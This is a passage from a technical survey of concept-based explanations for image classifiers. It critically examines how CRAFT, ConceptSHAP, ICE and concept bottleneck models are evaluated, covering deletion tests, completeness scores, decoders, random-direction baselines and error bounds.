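To compare the two measures, Fel and colleagues ranked the same concepts by Sobol index and by TCAV score. In the deletion test they removed the concepts from the sum, most important first, and recorded the logit of the class. In the insertion test they added them in the same order. They tested a ResNet-50 on 100,000 ImageNet images with each of five random seeds. The Sobol ranking made the logit fall faster under deletion and rise faster under insertion than the TCAV ranking did. The same was true when they replaced NMF with PCA or with two other factorisations. They plotted the curves without tabulating them, so the advantage is hard to quantify.

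With that many images, the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the design of the comparison favours Sobol indices. CRAFT computes them by shrinking concept scores towards zero and measuring the change in the logit. The deletion test does nearly the same thing by setting the scores to zero, so Sobol indices should do well on it. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) raises a related objection to concept interventions in general, which is that they take place inside the model being explained, so the intervention and the explanation depend on the same parameters. Its method regenerates the input instead.

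TCAV may also have been a weak baseline. If the concepts come from just before the final layer, every TCAV score is either 0 or 1, so most concepts are tied and their order is arbitrary.

Another limitation is that the curve starts at the logit of the rebuilt embedding u Vᵀ, not at the logit of h. Anything the concepts failed to capture is already missing when the test begins, so it doesn't lower the explanation's score.

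### Concepts as a dictionary, importance as attribution

In *Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues put these methods on a common footing. Finding concepts becomes a case of dictionary learning, the general problem of approximating data as combinations of a limited stock of vectors. That is the shared factorisation described earlier, and it lets researchers borrow measures of quality from an established field. Besides reconstruction error, the paper uses four of them:

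- sparsity, the share of concept scores that are zero;
- stability, which measures how much the directions change when the method runs on different subsets of the images;
- distribution distance, which compares the whole collection of reconstructions with the whole collection of real embeddings;
- an off-manifold score, which measures how far each reconstruction lies from the nearest real embedding.

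These results are for ResNet-50, averaged over ten classes with 16,000 images each. Higher is better for sparsity, and lower is better for the rest.

| Method | Sparsity | Stability | Distribution distance | Off-manifold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| NMF | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| PCA | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |

Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. On this network, the evidence for NMF is weaker than that suggests, since K-means matches or beats it on every measure except reconstruction. But NMF had the lower distribution distance on the two other networks they tried, and people find its concepts easier to name, so it is still a reasonable choice.

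None of these measures involves the network's output. In Fel and colleagues' example of a St Bernard on a lawn, "grass" may be essential for rebuilding the embedding but irrelevant to the answer "St Bernard". The importance step matters because a dictionary can score well on these measures and still explain the network's answer poorly.

For that step, the paper treats concept scores like the pixels of an image, so any method that measures the importance of pixels can also measure the importance of concepts. TCAV uses the plain gradient of the logit with respect to a concept score, and seven other pixel methods can be applied to concepts in the same way.

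The tests carry over too. C-Deletion and C-Insertion are the two tests from the CRAFT comparison, scored by the area under the curve. C-μFidelity removes random groups of concepts and measures how well each group's summed importance correlates with the drop in the output. Fel and colleagues applied the three tests to eight importance measures at four depths of a ResNet-50, and scores on each tended to be better closer to the network's output.

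### Why the best ranking is known in advance at the final layer

Just before the final linear layer, it is possible to work out which importance measure will win. For a class with weights w and constant b, the logit of the rebuilt embedding is

logit = b + u_1 (v_1 · w) + u_2 (v_2 · w) + …

Concept k contributes c_k = u_k (v_k · w) to the logit, so deleting it lowers the logit by exactly c_k, no matter which concepts have already been deleted. Deleting concepts in order from largest to smallest contribution therefore keeps the curve as low as possible at every step. Fel and colleagues prove this with matroid theory, which covers problems where taking the best item at each step also gives the best overall result.

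Four of the measures produce this order:

- Gradient Input multiplies a concept's score by the rate at which the logit rises with it.
- Occlusion sets the score to zero and records the drop in the logit.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the rates of change as the scores grow from zero to their actual values.
- RISE averages the logit over random masks that keep the concept.

At this layer, all four reduce to c_k, apart from a positive factor and a constant shared by all concepts. They also reach a C-μFidelity of exactly 1, the maximum.

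The plain gradient is v_k · w, which leaves out how strongly the concept is present. In the police van example, wheels scored 3 with a weight of 2, and lettering scored 1 with a weight of 5. The gradient ranks lettering first, but deleting lettering lowers the total from 11 to 6, while deleting wheels, which Gradient Input ranks first, lowers it to 5. Another measure, VarGrad, uses the variance of the gradient. It can't rank the concepts because the gradient of a linear function is constant, so every concept gets zero.

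CRAFT's Sobol indices are not among the four because they square the contributions, which removes their signs. Suppose the contributions are 4, 1 and −3, which add up to 2. The best order deletes 4, then 1, then −3, and the logit goes to −2, −3 and 0. The Sobol order deletes −3 second, so the logit goes to −2, 1 and 0. The two orders agree whenever no contribution is negative. Contributions can be negative, though, because many class weights are, even though NMF directions have no negative entries. In a ResNet-50 that Kumar and Ahuja examined, at most 51% of any class's weights were non-negative.

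The proof of optimality uses only the fact that the last layer is linear, so it holds for any set of directions. If CRAFT's 25 concepts were replaced with 25 random directions and ranked with Gradient Input, the ranking would still be optimal and C-μFidelity would still be 1. These results show that the importances fit the chosen concepts, but they are not evidence that the concepts themselves are faithful to the network.

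The result also depends on deleting a concept by setting its score to zero. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) studies the same question for pixels; four of its five authors also worked on CRAFT. It proves that even for a linear model, the optimal measures depend on the method of deletion. The same four measures are optimal if deletion replaces a value with zero. If deletion instead adds random noise to the value, the optimal measures are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy inputs, because the size of the change then depends on a feature's weight and not on its value.

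### Different ways to delete the same concept

Kumar and Ahuja tested how much this choice matters for concepts. The experiment is in the appendix to *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, an earlier version of their paper, written with Dalal. They found 12 concepts for the class "face" in a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, animals and faces. Then they deleted the concepts one by one from a single face photograph and recorded the network's probability for "face".

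K-means assigns each position in the image to one concept, so deleting a concept means replacing the vectors at its positions. Kumar and Ahuja deleted concepts in the same order with three different replacements: zeros, the average embedding of the class, and the average of the positions not yet deleted. The three probability curves were close together at the start and the end but separated between the fourth and the ninth deletion. Zeros made the probability fall fastest, so a tester who used zeros would rate the explanation higher than one who used averages.

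For NMF and PCA, they compared two other procedures. Reconstruction deletion, which CRAFT uses, drops the concept from the sum. Orthogonal deletion removes the embedding's component along the concept's direction. The curves again differed considerably.

For example, suppose the wheel direction is (1, 0) with a score of 2, and the lettering direction is (0.6, 0.8) with a score of 5. The embedding is then (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (5, 4), and if the class weights are (1, 1), the logit is 9. Dropping wheels from the sum leaves (3, 4) and a logit of 7. This remainder still points partly along the wheel direction, because lettering does. Orthogonal deletion removes that part as well, leaving (0, 4) and a logit of 4. The logit therefore falls by 2 under the first procedure and by 5 under the second, because the second also removes part of the lettering.

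Kumar and Ahuja conclude that nobody has settled which procedure is right. CRAFT's procedure can be partly defended, because CRAFT defines a concept's presence as its score in the sum. Setting that score to zero is therefore the natural way to remove the concept, and orthogonal deletion tests something different. This defense works only when all the methods being compared define scores by reconstruction, so it doesn't help compare CRAFT with K-means or with a method that scores concepts by dot product.

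PCA describes each embedding as a departure from the average, so the average face embedding remains after reconstruction deletion has removed all 12 concepts. The network may well still output "face", which a tester could mistake for a sign that the concepts were unimportant.

The experiment used only one photograph, which is enough to show that the curves can differ but not how much they usually do. Kumar and Ahuja also ranked the concepts by crude proxies for importance, using the length of the direction for K-means and NMF and the variance along it for PCA. For NMF the length is nearly arbitrary, since doubling a direction and halving its scores leaves the reconstruction unchanged. They report similar results with other orders, so the ranking is a smaller concern than the single image.

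### Embeddings that no photograph produces

In their other experiment, Kumar and Ahuja took the embeddings of all test images from an intermediate layer of a ResNet-50, deleted 10 concepts one at a time, and counted how many of the altered embeddings an out-of-distribution detector flagged. The detector compares an embedding with its nearest neighbours among real ones, as the off-manifold score in *Holistic Approach* does.

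With K-means and NMF, the detector flagged a substantially larger share of embeddings as more concepts were deleted. For NMF, the sharp rise came only after the seventh deletion, so the early part of an NMF deletion curve may be sound even if the later part isn't. With PCA, the detector flagged nothing, because each deletion moved the embedding closer to the average, which the detector classifies as normal. This movement toward the average may also mean that PCA deletions don't remove much.

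Removing all the K-means or NMF concepts leaves an embedding made up entirely of zeros, which the detector classified as normal. An ordinary photograph is very unlikely to produce such an embedding. Picard and colleagues obtained images with an embedding of roughly zero just before the final layer, but only by generating them artificially. If the detector can fail to flag such an unusual embedding, its count of flagged embeddings is only a rough guide.

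How much off-manifold embeddings matter depends on the layers that follow. A non-linear network can respond unpredictably to vectors that never occur in practice. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on pixel explanations in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and so hid its reliance on features it should not have used. A linear layer can't behave differently on unrealistic vectors in this way, because it applies the same weights to every vector. Kumar and Ahuja extend the objection to deletions inside the network, but they tested the detector on an earlier layer. The objection is much weaker just before the final layer, where most of these methods look for concepts, because the only layer that follows is linear.

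This is a point in favour of CRAFT's test, but deletion is safest just before the final layer, where the best ranking can be calculated and an experiment adds little. An experiment would be more useful at earlier layers, where CRAFT looks for its sub-concepts and the best ranking can't be worked out in advance, but altered embeddings can give misleading results there. It is also unclear why all three tests give better scores towards the output. The importances may be more faithful there, or the remaining part of the network may just be closer to linear.

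### Can deletion still rank methods?

Defenders of deletion can argue that even if the score depends on how a tester deletes concepts, the test still identifies the better method when method A beats method B under every procedure. Kumar and Ahuja give two answers.

They first argue that a measure should be able to assess a single explanation on its own. This objection is serious for someone deciding whether to trust a particular explanation of a medical classifier, because the best of five unfaithful explanations is still unfaithful. It matters little to a researcher choosing between methods, who only needs a ranking. A random baseline would also partly address the objection by giving a single explanation a reference point.

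Their other answer is that people can design methods to suit a particular way of deleting. Someone could choose directions and importances that do well when deletion means zeroing but might do badly under another procedure. This is the better argument, because it gives a reason to doubt that rankings stay the same. Kumar and Ahuja offer no example, though, and their face experiment doesn't check whether the ranking of K-means, NMF and PCA changes with the procedure.

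For pixels, Picard and colleagues checked whether the results of the deletion test depend on what replaces the deleted pixels. They ran the test on more than 15 heatmap methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet images, with replacements that included noise, a single value and a local average. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, even though no method had been designed to exploit the test.

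Insertion rankings were much steadier, but this does little to support the defence, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so heavily altered that they were out of distribution for the network. A method could score well by quickly bringing the images back into distribution, so the ranking could stay stable without measuring faithfulness. The experiment also tested pixels rather than concepts. A concept version would be easy to run, but until someone runs it, the assumption that rankings are stable has no direct support, and the closest evidence is against it.

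Deletion is more reliable when used for a narrower purpose. *FaCT* (2025), which presents another way to trace decisions through concepts, uses the deletion test only to compare importance measures on the same concepts at the same layer. Otherwise, differences in the number of concepts, or in how importance is spread among them, could affect the result. CRAFT's comparison of Sobol indices with TCAV scores meets this condition, so it supports the claim that Sobol indices rank CRAFT's concepts better when deletion means setting scores to zero. Comparing CRAFT's deletion curve with one for PCA or K-means would not meet it, because the concepts differ and PCA keeps its average throughout.

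## ConceptSHAP: when a trained network stands between the concepts and the output

ACE might return ten concepts that each matter to the network, with high TCAV scores, but together leave out most of what determines its answer. Removing the concepts one at a time wouldn't reveal what was missing. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) made this their main objection to ACE in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, ConceptSHAP, comes with a test that keeps the concept scores, discards everything else about the image, and measures how often the network still gets the right answer.

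### The completeness score

The later layers of a network take embeddings as input, so Yeh and colleagues train a small network, the decoder, to turn concept scores back into an embedding.

1. They take the embedding at each grid position of an intermediate layer, scale it to length one, and compute its dot product with each concept direction.
2. They set scores below a threshold to zero, because a low score only means that the patch doesn't resemble the concept. They then rescale the scores at each position to length one.
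3. The decoder, which has two layers and 500 hidden units, takes the scores from all positions and outputs an estimate of the whole embedding.
4. The rest of the original network runs on this estimate and produces a class.

The completeness of a set of concepts is then

completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

where A_concepts is the accuracy with the best possible decoder, A_model is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a network with 50 classes is right on 90% of images, and on 80% when it runs on decoded concept scores. Guessing gives 2%, so completeness is 0.78 / 0.88, or about 0.89.

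All of these accuracies measure agreement with the true label, not with the model's own prediction. If the model mislabels 10% of images and the decoded version mislabels a different 10%, completeness is a perfect 1 even though the two disagree on a fifth of the images. Even the weakest kind of faithfulness in the UFO paper is stricter, because it requires the explanation to reproduce the predicted class. Scoring against the true label is odd for a tool meant to explain models, since people often want an explanation when the model has made a mistake.

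Yeh and colleagues illustrate the need for the score with a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of concepts is present and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If the explanation leaves out even one concept, the rest give no information about the output, and completeness is 0. If it includes all of them, completeness is 1. TCAV could miss these concepts because adding one raises the output on half of the images and lowers it on the other half.

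### Learning the concepts and sharing out the credit

ConceptSHAP doesn't cluster or factorise embeddings. It adjusts the concept directions and the decoder together, by gradient descent, to make the correct label as probable as possible. Nothing in that goal makes a direction recognisable to people, so Yeh and colleagues add two terms:

λ₁ × (average similarity between a concept and its K nearest patches) − λ₂ × (average similarity between two concepts)

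The first term rewards directions whose top patches all lie close to them, so that each row of patches looks coherent. The second penalises directions that resemble one another, but it only partly prevents duplicates. Yeh and colleagues learned 70 concepts for an Inception-V3 network on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and had only 53 left after they removed near-duplicates.

The concepts are shared across classes. One row of grass patches, for example, was important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

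For importance, they use Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Here the payoff is completeness. With m concepts, the importance of concept i is

s_i = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ completeness(S and i) − completeness(S) ]

This is the average gain from adding concept i, taken over every order in which the concepts can be added. Suppose wheels alone give a completeness of 0.5, lettering alone gives 0.6, and both together give 0.8. Wheels add 0.5 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their importance is 0.35. Lettering adds 0.6 or 0.3, so its importance is 0.45. The two importances sum to 0.8, the completeness of the pair, and Shapley's rule guarantees this in general. It also gives zero to a concept that never helps. Because 53 concepts have about nine million billion subsets, in practice people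 estimate the values from a sample.

A concept's Shapley importance measures how much it helps the decoder, which can differ from how strongly it affects the model. In Yeh and colleagues' experiment on film reviews, the classifier gave the reviews an average score of 0.516, with low scores for negative reviews. Appending phrases typical of one negative concept to every review lowered the average to 0.103. Phrases from a second negative concept lowered it only to 0.364, and random sentences hardly changed it. Yet the second concept had the higher importance, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first concept may not cover. That may well be right, but ranking the two concepts by importance would still give the wrong order for their effect on the classifier.

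### Images with a known answer

The best evidence for ConceptSHAP comes from artificial images for which Yeh and colleagues knew the right concepts in advance. Each of 15 shapes appears in an image with probability one half, and the colours are random. The network has to predict 15 yes-or-no labels that depend only on the first five shapes. One label, for instance, is "yes" if shape 2, 3 or 4 is present. A five-layer convolutional network trained on 48,000 images reached 99.9% accuracy, so it must have detected those five shapes in some form.

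Each method then had to find five concepts. Twenty people looked at the ten nearest patches for each concept and picked the shape the patches had in common. Each person judged two methods, so each method had eight judges. Yeh and colleagues also computed an alignment score, which uses no human judges and measures how well the directions separate patches with a given shape from patches without it.

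| Method | Correct shapes found, out of 5 | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, with square patches | 3.0 | 0.74 |
| ACE, with image segments | 2.75 | not computed |
| K-means | 3.75 | 0.86 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 0.88 |
| ConceptSHAP | 5.0 | 0.98 |

Picking five different shapes at random would get 1.7 right on average, so every method beat chance, and ConceptSHAP made no errors. It had an advantage because it learned its directions from labels that depend on exactly these five shapes, while K-means and PCA used only the embeddings. That advantage is intended, since the method's purpose is to use the output to decide which patterns matter. Setting every method to find five concepts also made the task easier than it would be on photographs, where nobody knows the right number.

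ConceptSHAP also had the highest completeness, both here and on the animal photographs, though it was the only method compared that optimised for it. So the experiment shows that the right concepts can get a high score, but it doesn't rule out that wrong ones can too.

### What the best decoder can do

Completeness uses the best accuracy that any decoder achieves. If the decoder can be any function, a high completeness score is almost no evidence that the concepts are meaningful. Suppose a few arbitrary directions give each validation image a slightly different set of scores. A decoder can then work as a lookup table, mapping each image's scores to an embedding that the network classifies correctly, so completeness reaches its maximum whatever the directions mean.

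In practice the score is informative because a real decoder has a limited size and has to work on images it wasn't trained on, but the score then depends on those limits. One of the NeurIPS reviewers of *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) listed the decoder's architecture first among the settings whose effect the paper had not carefully discussed. The reviewer was satisfied with the reply, but the score depends on the decoder by definition, so two laboratories with different decoders could report different completeness for the same concepts in the same network.

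A decoder doesn't even need to be large if there are enough directions. Take an embedding with two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and two directions picked without any thought, (1, 2) and (3, −1). The concept scores are

s₁ = h₁ + 2h₂ and s₂ = 3h₁ − h₂

and solving these equations gives back the embedding:

h₁ = (s₁ + 2s₂) / 7 and h₂ = (3s₁ − s₂) / 7

If the class weights are (3, 4), the logit is 3h₁ + 4h₂ = (15s₁ + 2s₂) / 7. For the embedding (2, 1), the scores are 4 and 5, and the formula gives 70 / 7 = 10, which equals the true logit, 3·2 + 4·1. The same method works for an embedding of 2,048 numbers and 2,048 random directions, because random directions are almost never linearly dependent. A linear decoder can therefore recover every logit exactly from meaningless concepts.

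With fewer directions, the recovery gets worse only gradually. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that for k random directions and an embedding of d numbers, the best linear formula predicts a logit with an average squared error of at most

λ (1 − k/d) |w|²

when k is less than d, and of zero otherwise. Here |w| is the length of the class's weight vector and λ is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. Half as many directions as dimensions halves this bound.

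Real embeddings are even easier to recover because they don't fill the whole embedding space. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) showed that if all embeddings lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random directions are enough to recover them exactly, however large d is. If they lie on a curved surface instead, the number of directions needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension m but only with the logarithm of d. Undoing the projection then requires a non-linear decoder, such as a small neural network like ConceptSHAP's.

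These proofs don't apply exactly to ConceptSHAP, because its threshold erases low scores and its rescaling erases the scores' overall size before they reach the decoder. But the decoder still receives every concept's score at every position. On a seven-by-seven grid, five concepts supply 245 numbers, many more than the five rows of patches suggest.

### Random concepts in bottleneck models

Researchers have tested random directions most thoroughly on post-hoc concept bottleneck models. These models keep a trained network frozen up to its embedding, compute scores for a list of named concepts, and use a newly trained final layer to predict the class from the scores. The concept directions come either from a separate collection of labelled images or from labels assigned by a vision-language model.

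Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced the named concepts with random directions of length one, froze them, and trained only the final layer. They tested this on images of bird species, two collections of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and *Elements*, a set of artificial images of coloured, textured shapes. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck, and a separate linear decoder reconstructed the embeddings more accurately. The better reconstruction supports the explanation that the directions simply passed the embedding through. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than random ones of the same size.

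They report these results as curves, but Srivastava and colleagues give figures for a similar comparison, in which they limited the final layer to an average of five concepts per class. They also averaged accuracy over six limits from 5 to 30. LF-CBM is an earlier bottleneck model that takes its concepts from a language model. VLG-CBM, their own model, uses an object detector to check that concepts are visible in the image.

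| Test | Random directions | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 5 concepts per class | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |
| Birds, average over limits | 73.4% | 69.1% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, 5 concepts per class | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet, average over limits | 62.0% | 67.9% | 74.0% |

On birds, random directions beat a published method. On ImageNet, they were far behind with five concepts per class, but much of the gap closed when more concepts were allowed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models only at a small, fixed number of concepts per class. This helps, but the bird result shows it isn't always enough. The five concepts for each species could still be selected from 512 random directions, so there were many chances to find useful ones by luck.

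Scores on a continuous scale make this easier. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts contain no information about the answer. A bottleneck with continuous scores was still highly accurate, but accuracy fell to about 50% when each score had to be yes or no. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a check that replaces a model's predicted concept values with the correct ones. Three kinds of bottleneck became more accurate, as expected if they rely on the concepts. The accuracy of LF-CBM fell sharply, so its final layer must have been using other information in the scores.

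### Where named concepts differ from discovered ones

Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't indicate whether a bottleneck's concepts are meaningful, and they test the directions themselves. On *Elements* the correct rule from concepts to classes is known, so they replaced the trained final layer with one that applies this rule. With directions learned from images that looked quite different, the trained layer classified every image correctly, but the correct rule did so for only 21%. With VLG-CBM the figures were 100% and 4%, where guessing gives about 3%. The trained layers evidently used the scores in ways that had little to do with the concepts' names.

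They propose measures for two causes of this. If the directions come from a separate image collection, they train a classifier to distinguish its embeddings from the task's. The easier they are to tell apart, the less the directions should be trusted. This measure needs no concept labels for the task, and it correlated above 0.9 with the actual errors on *Elements* and above 0.85 on birds. If the labels come from a vision-language model, they measure how large the label errors are and whether these correlate with the embedding. Random errors average out in training (directions learned from labels with 25% random noise were 98% accurate), but errors that correlate with the embedding, such as labeling every stretch of water "boat", do not.

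The correlation is unreliable by itself. The object detector used in VLG-CBM ranked best of three labelling models by this measure, even though the bottleneck trained on the detector's labels had the 4% result.

Most of this can't be applied to unsupervised concepts. Someone with labelled images can test whether a direction named "striped" detects stripes, but a direction that ConceptSHAP discovers has no name until a person looks at the patches, so there is no correct value to compare it with and no correct rule to substitute. Faithfulness also means something different in the two cases, because a bottleneck's final layer is part of the model that makes the predictions, and a user can inspect its weights. ConceptSHAP's decoder is part of neither the original model nor the explanation.

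The random baseline also applies here and would take little compute, but Yeh and colleagues don't include one in their comparison. The closest they come is a version of ConceptSHAP trained without the completeness goal, which scored much lower on completeness than the full method. So in their experiments the decoder couldn't recover the answer from just any directions, and the problem may be mild when there are few concepts. But without random directions in the comparison, we can't tell how much of a score is due to the concepts.

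### The case for a strong decoder

Researchers who study language models have had a similar debate. They train classifiers, called probes, to predict grammatical properties from a model's internal vectors. Many preferred simple probes because a powerful one might learn the task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues instead that if the goal is to estimate how much information the vectors contain, the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

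The same reasoning supports using ConceptSHAP to test whether a set of concepts leaves anything out. If a weak decoder fails, the concepts may be incomplete or the decoder may be too simple. A linear decoder may be unable to rebuild embeddings that lie on a curved surface, even when the concept scores contain enough information to do so. Failure by a strong decoder makes it more likely that the concepts lack information, which no reader could then recover from them. A strong decoder is therefore the right choice for this test, and a low score is the informative result. A low score is still not conclusive, because training can go wrong, and Kumar and Ahuja found that a decoder of this kind did badly on concepts that determine the logits exactly.

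A high score is harder to interpret. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a representation that is rich in knowledge and a probe that has learned the task, and they show that two proposed controls for the probe's own learning are nearly equivalent. For concepts, a natural control would be the completeness of the same number of random directions, measured with the same decoder. Information alone is also a very lenient standard. The raw pixels of a photograph contain everything the network uses, so they would count as complete even though they explain nothing.

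Completeness therefore doesn't show whether the explanation people see accounts for the prediction. In the XOR model with two concepts, completeness is 1 and each concept has a Shapley importance of one half. A reader who multiplies each concept's score by its importance and adds the results gets 0 when neither concept is present, one half when only one is, and 1 when both are. The model outputs 0, 1 and 0 in those cases. The explanation gives the wrong answer when both concepts appear, even though the concept set is complete, because the later layers of the original network combine the concepts and the explanation doesn't show how.

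The decoder is an extra step that the reader doesn't see, and it can be large. In Kumar and Ahuja's experiments, it had about a million learned parameters. Computing the logits from the concept scores took about 205 million arithmetic operations, compared with 200 for multiplying the scores by the importances and adding. The decoder also doesn't use the importances, so replacing them with random numbers wouldn't change completeness.

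Even with a linear final layer, an explanation can omit much of what determines the prediction if the layer uses many concepts and the user sees only a few. In bird classifiers with no limit on concepts per class, Srivastava and colleagues kept only each class's five largest weights, roughly what a short explanation would show. The predicted species changed for 49% of images with LF-CBM, and for 81% and 98% with two other models.

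## ICE: rebuilding the embedding and running the rest of the model

ICE rebuilds an embedding from concept scores by multiplying each concept direction by its score and adding the results. It then runs the rest of the original classifier on the sum, and Zhang and colleagues compare the output with what the classifier computes from the real embedding. ConceptSHAP needs a trained network to rebuild the embedding, but ICE trains nothing between the concepts and the output, so it has no decoder whose size could inflate the faithfulness score.

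### What a reader of an ICE explanation sees

ICE explains one class at a time. To explain the police van class, for example, it runs photographs of police vans through the network and keeps the vector at each grid position just before the final averaging. In a ResNet-50, a thousand photographs give 49,000 vectors. NMF then finds the concept directions from these vectors.

For a new photograph, ICE keeps the directions fixed and searches for the best scores, as CRAFT does, but it does this separately at each grid position. Each concept then has a seven-by-seven map of scores showing where it appears, and the average of that map is the concept's score for the whole photograph.

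The reader gets three numbers per concept. An explanation of "police van" might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Lettering | 0.5 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Road | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

A concept's weight is the dot product of its direction with the class weights, and its contribution is its score times that weight. Here the contributions add up to 7.0. If the class's constant is 0.3, the total is 7.3, which is exactly the logit the network computes from the rebuilt embedding.

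To see why the sum is exact, write u_sk for the score of concept k at position s, and ū_k for its average over the 49 positions. The network averages the rebuilt vectors, which gives

ĥ = (1/49) × (sum over s and k of u_sk v_k) = ū_1 v_1 + ū_2 v_2 + …

because averaging a sum is the same as summing the averages. The final layer takes the dot product of ĥ with w and adds b, so, as with CRAFT, concept k contributes ū_k (w · v_k) to the rebuilt logit. Each contribution is one row of the table. The argument uses only the linearity of the two steps, so it holds for any directions, however they were found. It doesn't extend to probabilities, because softmax isn't linear.

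The sum equals the rebuilt logit exactly, but it can differ from the model's own logit. If the model's logit for this photograph is 8.1, the sum is 0.8 too low because the concepts miss part of the embedding. MCD would list that part as a leftover, so its total would match the model's logit. ICE leaves that part out, so the size of the gap can count against the explanation.

### Two measures of fidelity

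Kumar and Ahuja write out the two measures that ICE uses. The first is the relative error on the logit of the true class t, averaged over images:

average of |y_t − ŷ_t| / |y_t|

where y_t is the model's logit and ŷ_t is the rebuilt one. In the example it is 0.8 / 8.1, or about 10%. The second is top-1 agreement between the model and its rebuilt version.

The relative error can be small when the prediction changes and large when it doesn't. Suppose the model gives "police van" a logit of 10 and "ambulance" 9. A reconstruction that gives 9.5 and 9.8 has a relative error of 5%, but it predicts an ambulance. One that gives 5 and 4 has an error of 50%, but if every other logit also drops by 5, the probabilities don't change. Top-1 agreement detects the first problem, but neither measure would detect a change in the order of the classes below the top one.

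Zhang and colleagues compared NMF with PCA and K-means and concluded that NMF was superior in interpretability and fidelity. However, both NMF and PCA caused only a small loss of accuracy, and PCA always gives the best reconstruction for a given number of directions. How far that advantage carries over to the logits depends on how the final layer transforms the reconstruction errors.

### What a small reconstruction error guarantees

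In September 2026, Kůr and colleagues connected reconstruction error to the other errors an explanation of this kind can have. They measure all of them as root mean squares over images:

- Reconstruction error is the distance between h and ĥ.
- Fidelity error is the distance between the model's output on h and its output on ĥ.
- Completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve, including functions nobody has thought of.
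- Attribution error is the distance between the model's logit and the sum of the contributions shown, plus a constant.
- Additivity error is the distance between that sum and the rebuilt logit.

The first result is a chain:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

L is again a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the rest of the network can stretch a distance between embeddings, so the right-hand inequality holds for each image by definition. It still holds after squaring, averaging and taking the root. The left-hand inequality holds because rebuilding the embedding and running the rest of the network is one function of the scores, and the best possible function can't do worse.

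The second result is about contributions:

attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

This is the triangle inequality. The distance from the model's logit to the sum of contributions is at most the distance from the model's logit to the rebuilt logit plus the distance from the rebuilt logit to the sum. The additivity error is zero when the decoder, which maps scores to the embedding, and the rest of the network are both affine (linear apart from added constants). The police van example derives this, and it means ICE's attribution error equals its fidelity error.

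If either part is non-linear, contributions may not add up. For this case, Kůr and colleagues bound the additivity error by M times the root of the average fourth power of the score vector's length, where M limits how fast the gradient can change. The proof replaces the non-linear function with a linear approximation and applies the standard bound on the approximation's error. With a non-linear decoder, the bounds on attribution error were between about 1,700 and 2,700, while the additivity errors never exceeded 4.5, so the bounds are too loose to be of much practical use.

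They tested the affine case on a ResNet-50 with 5, 25 and 50 concepts shared across all of ImageNet. The sum of the contributions matched the rebuilt logit to within 0.00002, but the rebuilt logit differed from the model's own by about 6. An error of that size on one logit multiplies or divides that class's odds by about 400. Class-specific concepts should do much better than 50 concepts shared across a thousand classes, but the example shows that an exact sum is, by itself, weak evidence of faithfulness.

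Their measurements also help compare factorisations. With 25 concepts and the cut before the final layer, fidelity error was 0.265 of its bound for PCA and 0.264 for both NMF and K-means. Since L is the same for all three, the error in the logits is almost proportional to the error in the rebuilt embedding. If the same proportion holds for the ten ImageNet classes on which Fel and colleagues measured reconstruction error, NMF's logits are about 6% further off than PCA's, and K-means's are about 22% further off. So the case for NMF over PCA should probably rest on interpretability, though NMF does have higher fidelity than K-means.

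With the cut before the averaging step, fidelity error was only a tenth of the bound, because errors at different positions partly cancel. Training a new function from scores to outputs reduced the error by at most about 9%. This result mildly favors ICE, since a trained decoder like ConceptSHAP's would have helped little here, although a better function than the ones tested might exist.

Even with these bounds, the reconstruction can still change the predicted class. Suppose two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), the embedding is (2.0, 1.9) and the reconstruction is (1.9, 2.0). The error is about 5% of the embedding's length, but the prediction changes from the first class to the second. To be sure that class i stays ahead of class j on a particular image, the gap between their logits has to exceed |w_i − w_j| × |h − ĥ|. The averaged bounds don't establish this for individual images.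 If all the error fell on one image in a hundred, the error on those images would be ten times the root mean square.

The bounds also hold for random directions, and with enough random directions every error in the chain is zero. Kůr and colleagues state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately.

### The importances go untested

Kumar and Ahuja want a surrogate to be simple enough for a person to follow, to use every part of the explanation, and to be scored on all outputs. They think ICE's measures fail all three requirements. The original network computes the output from the concepts, so a good score may reflect the network more than what the reader sees.

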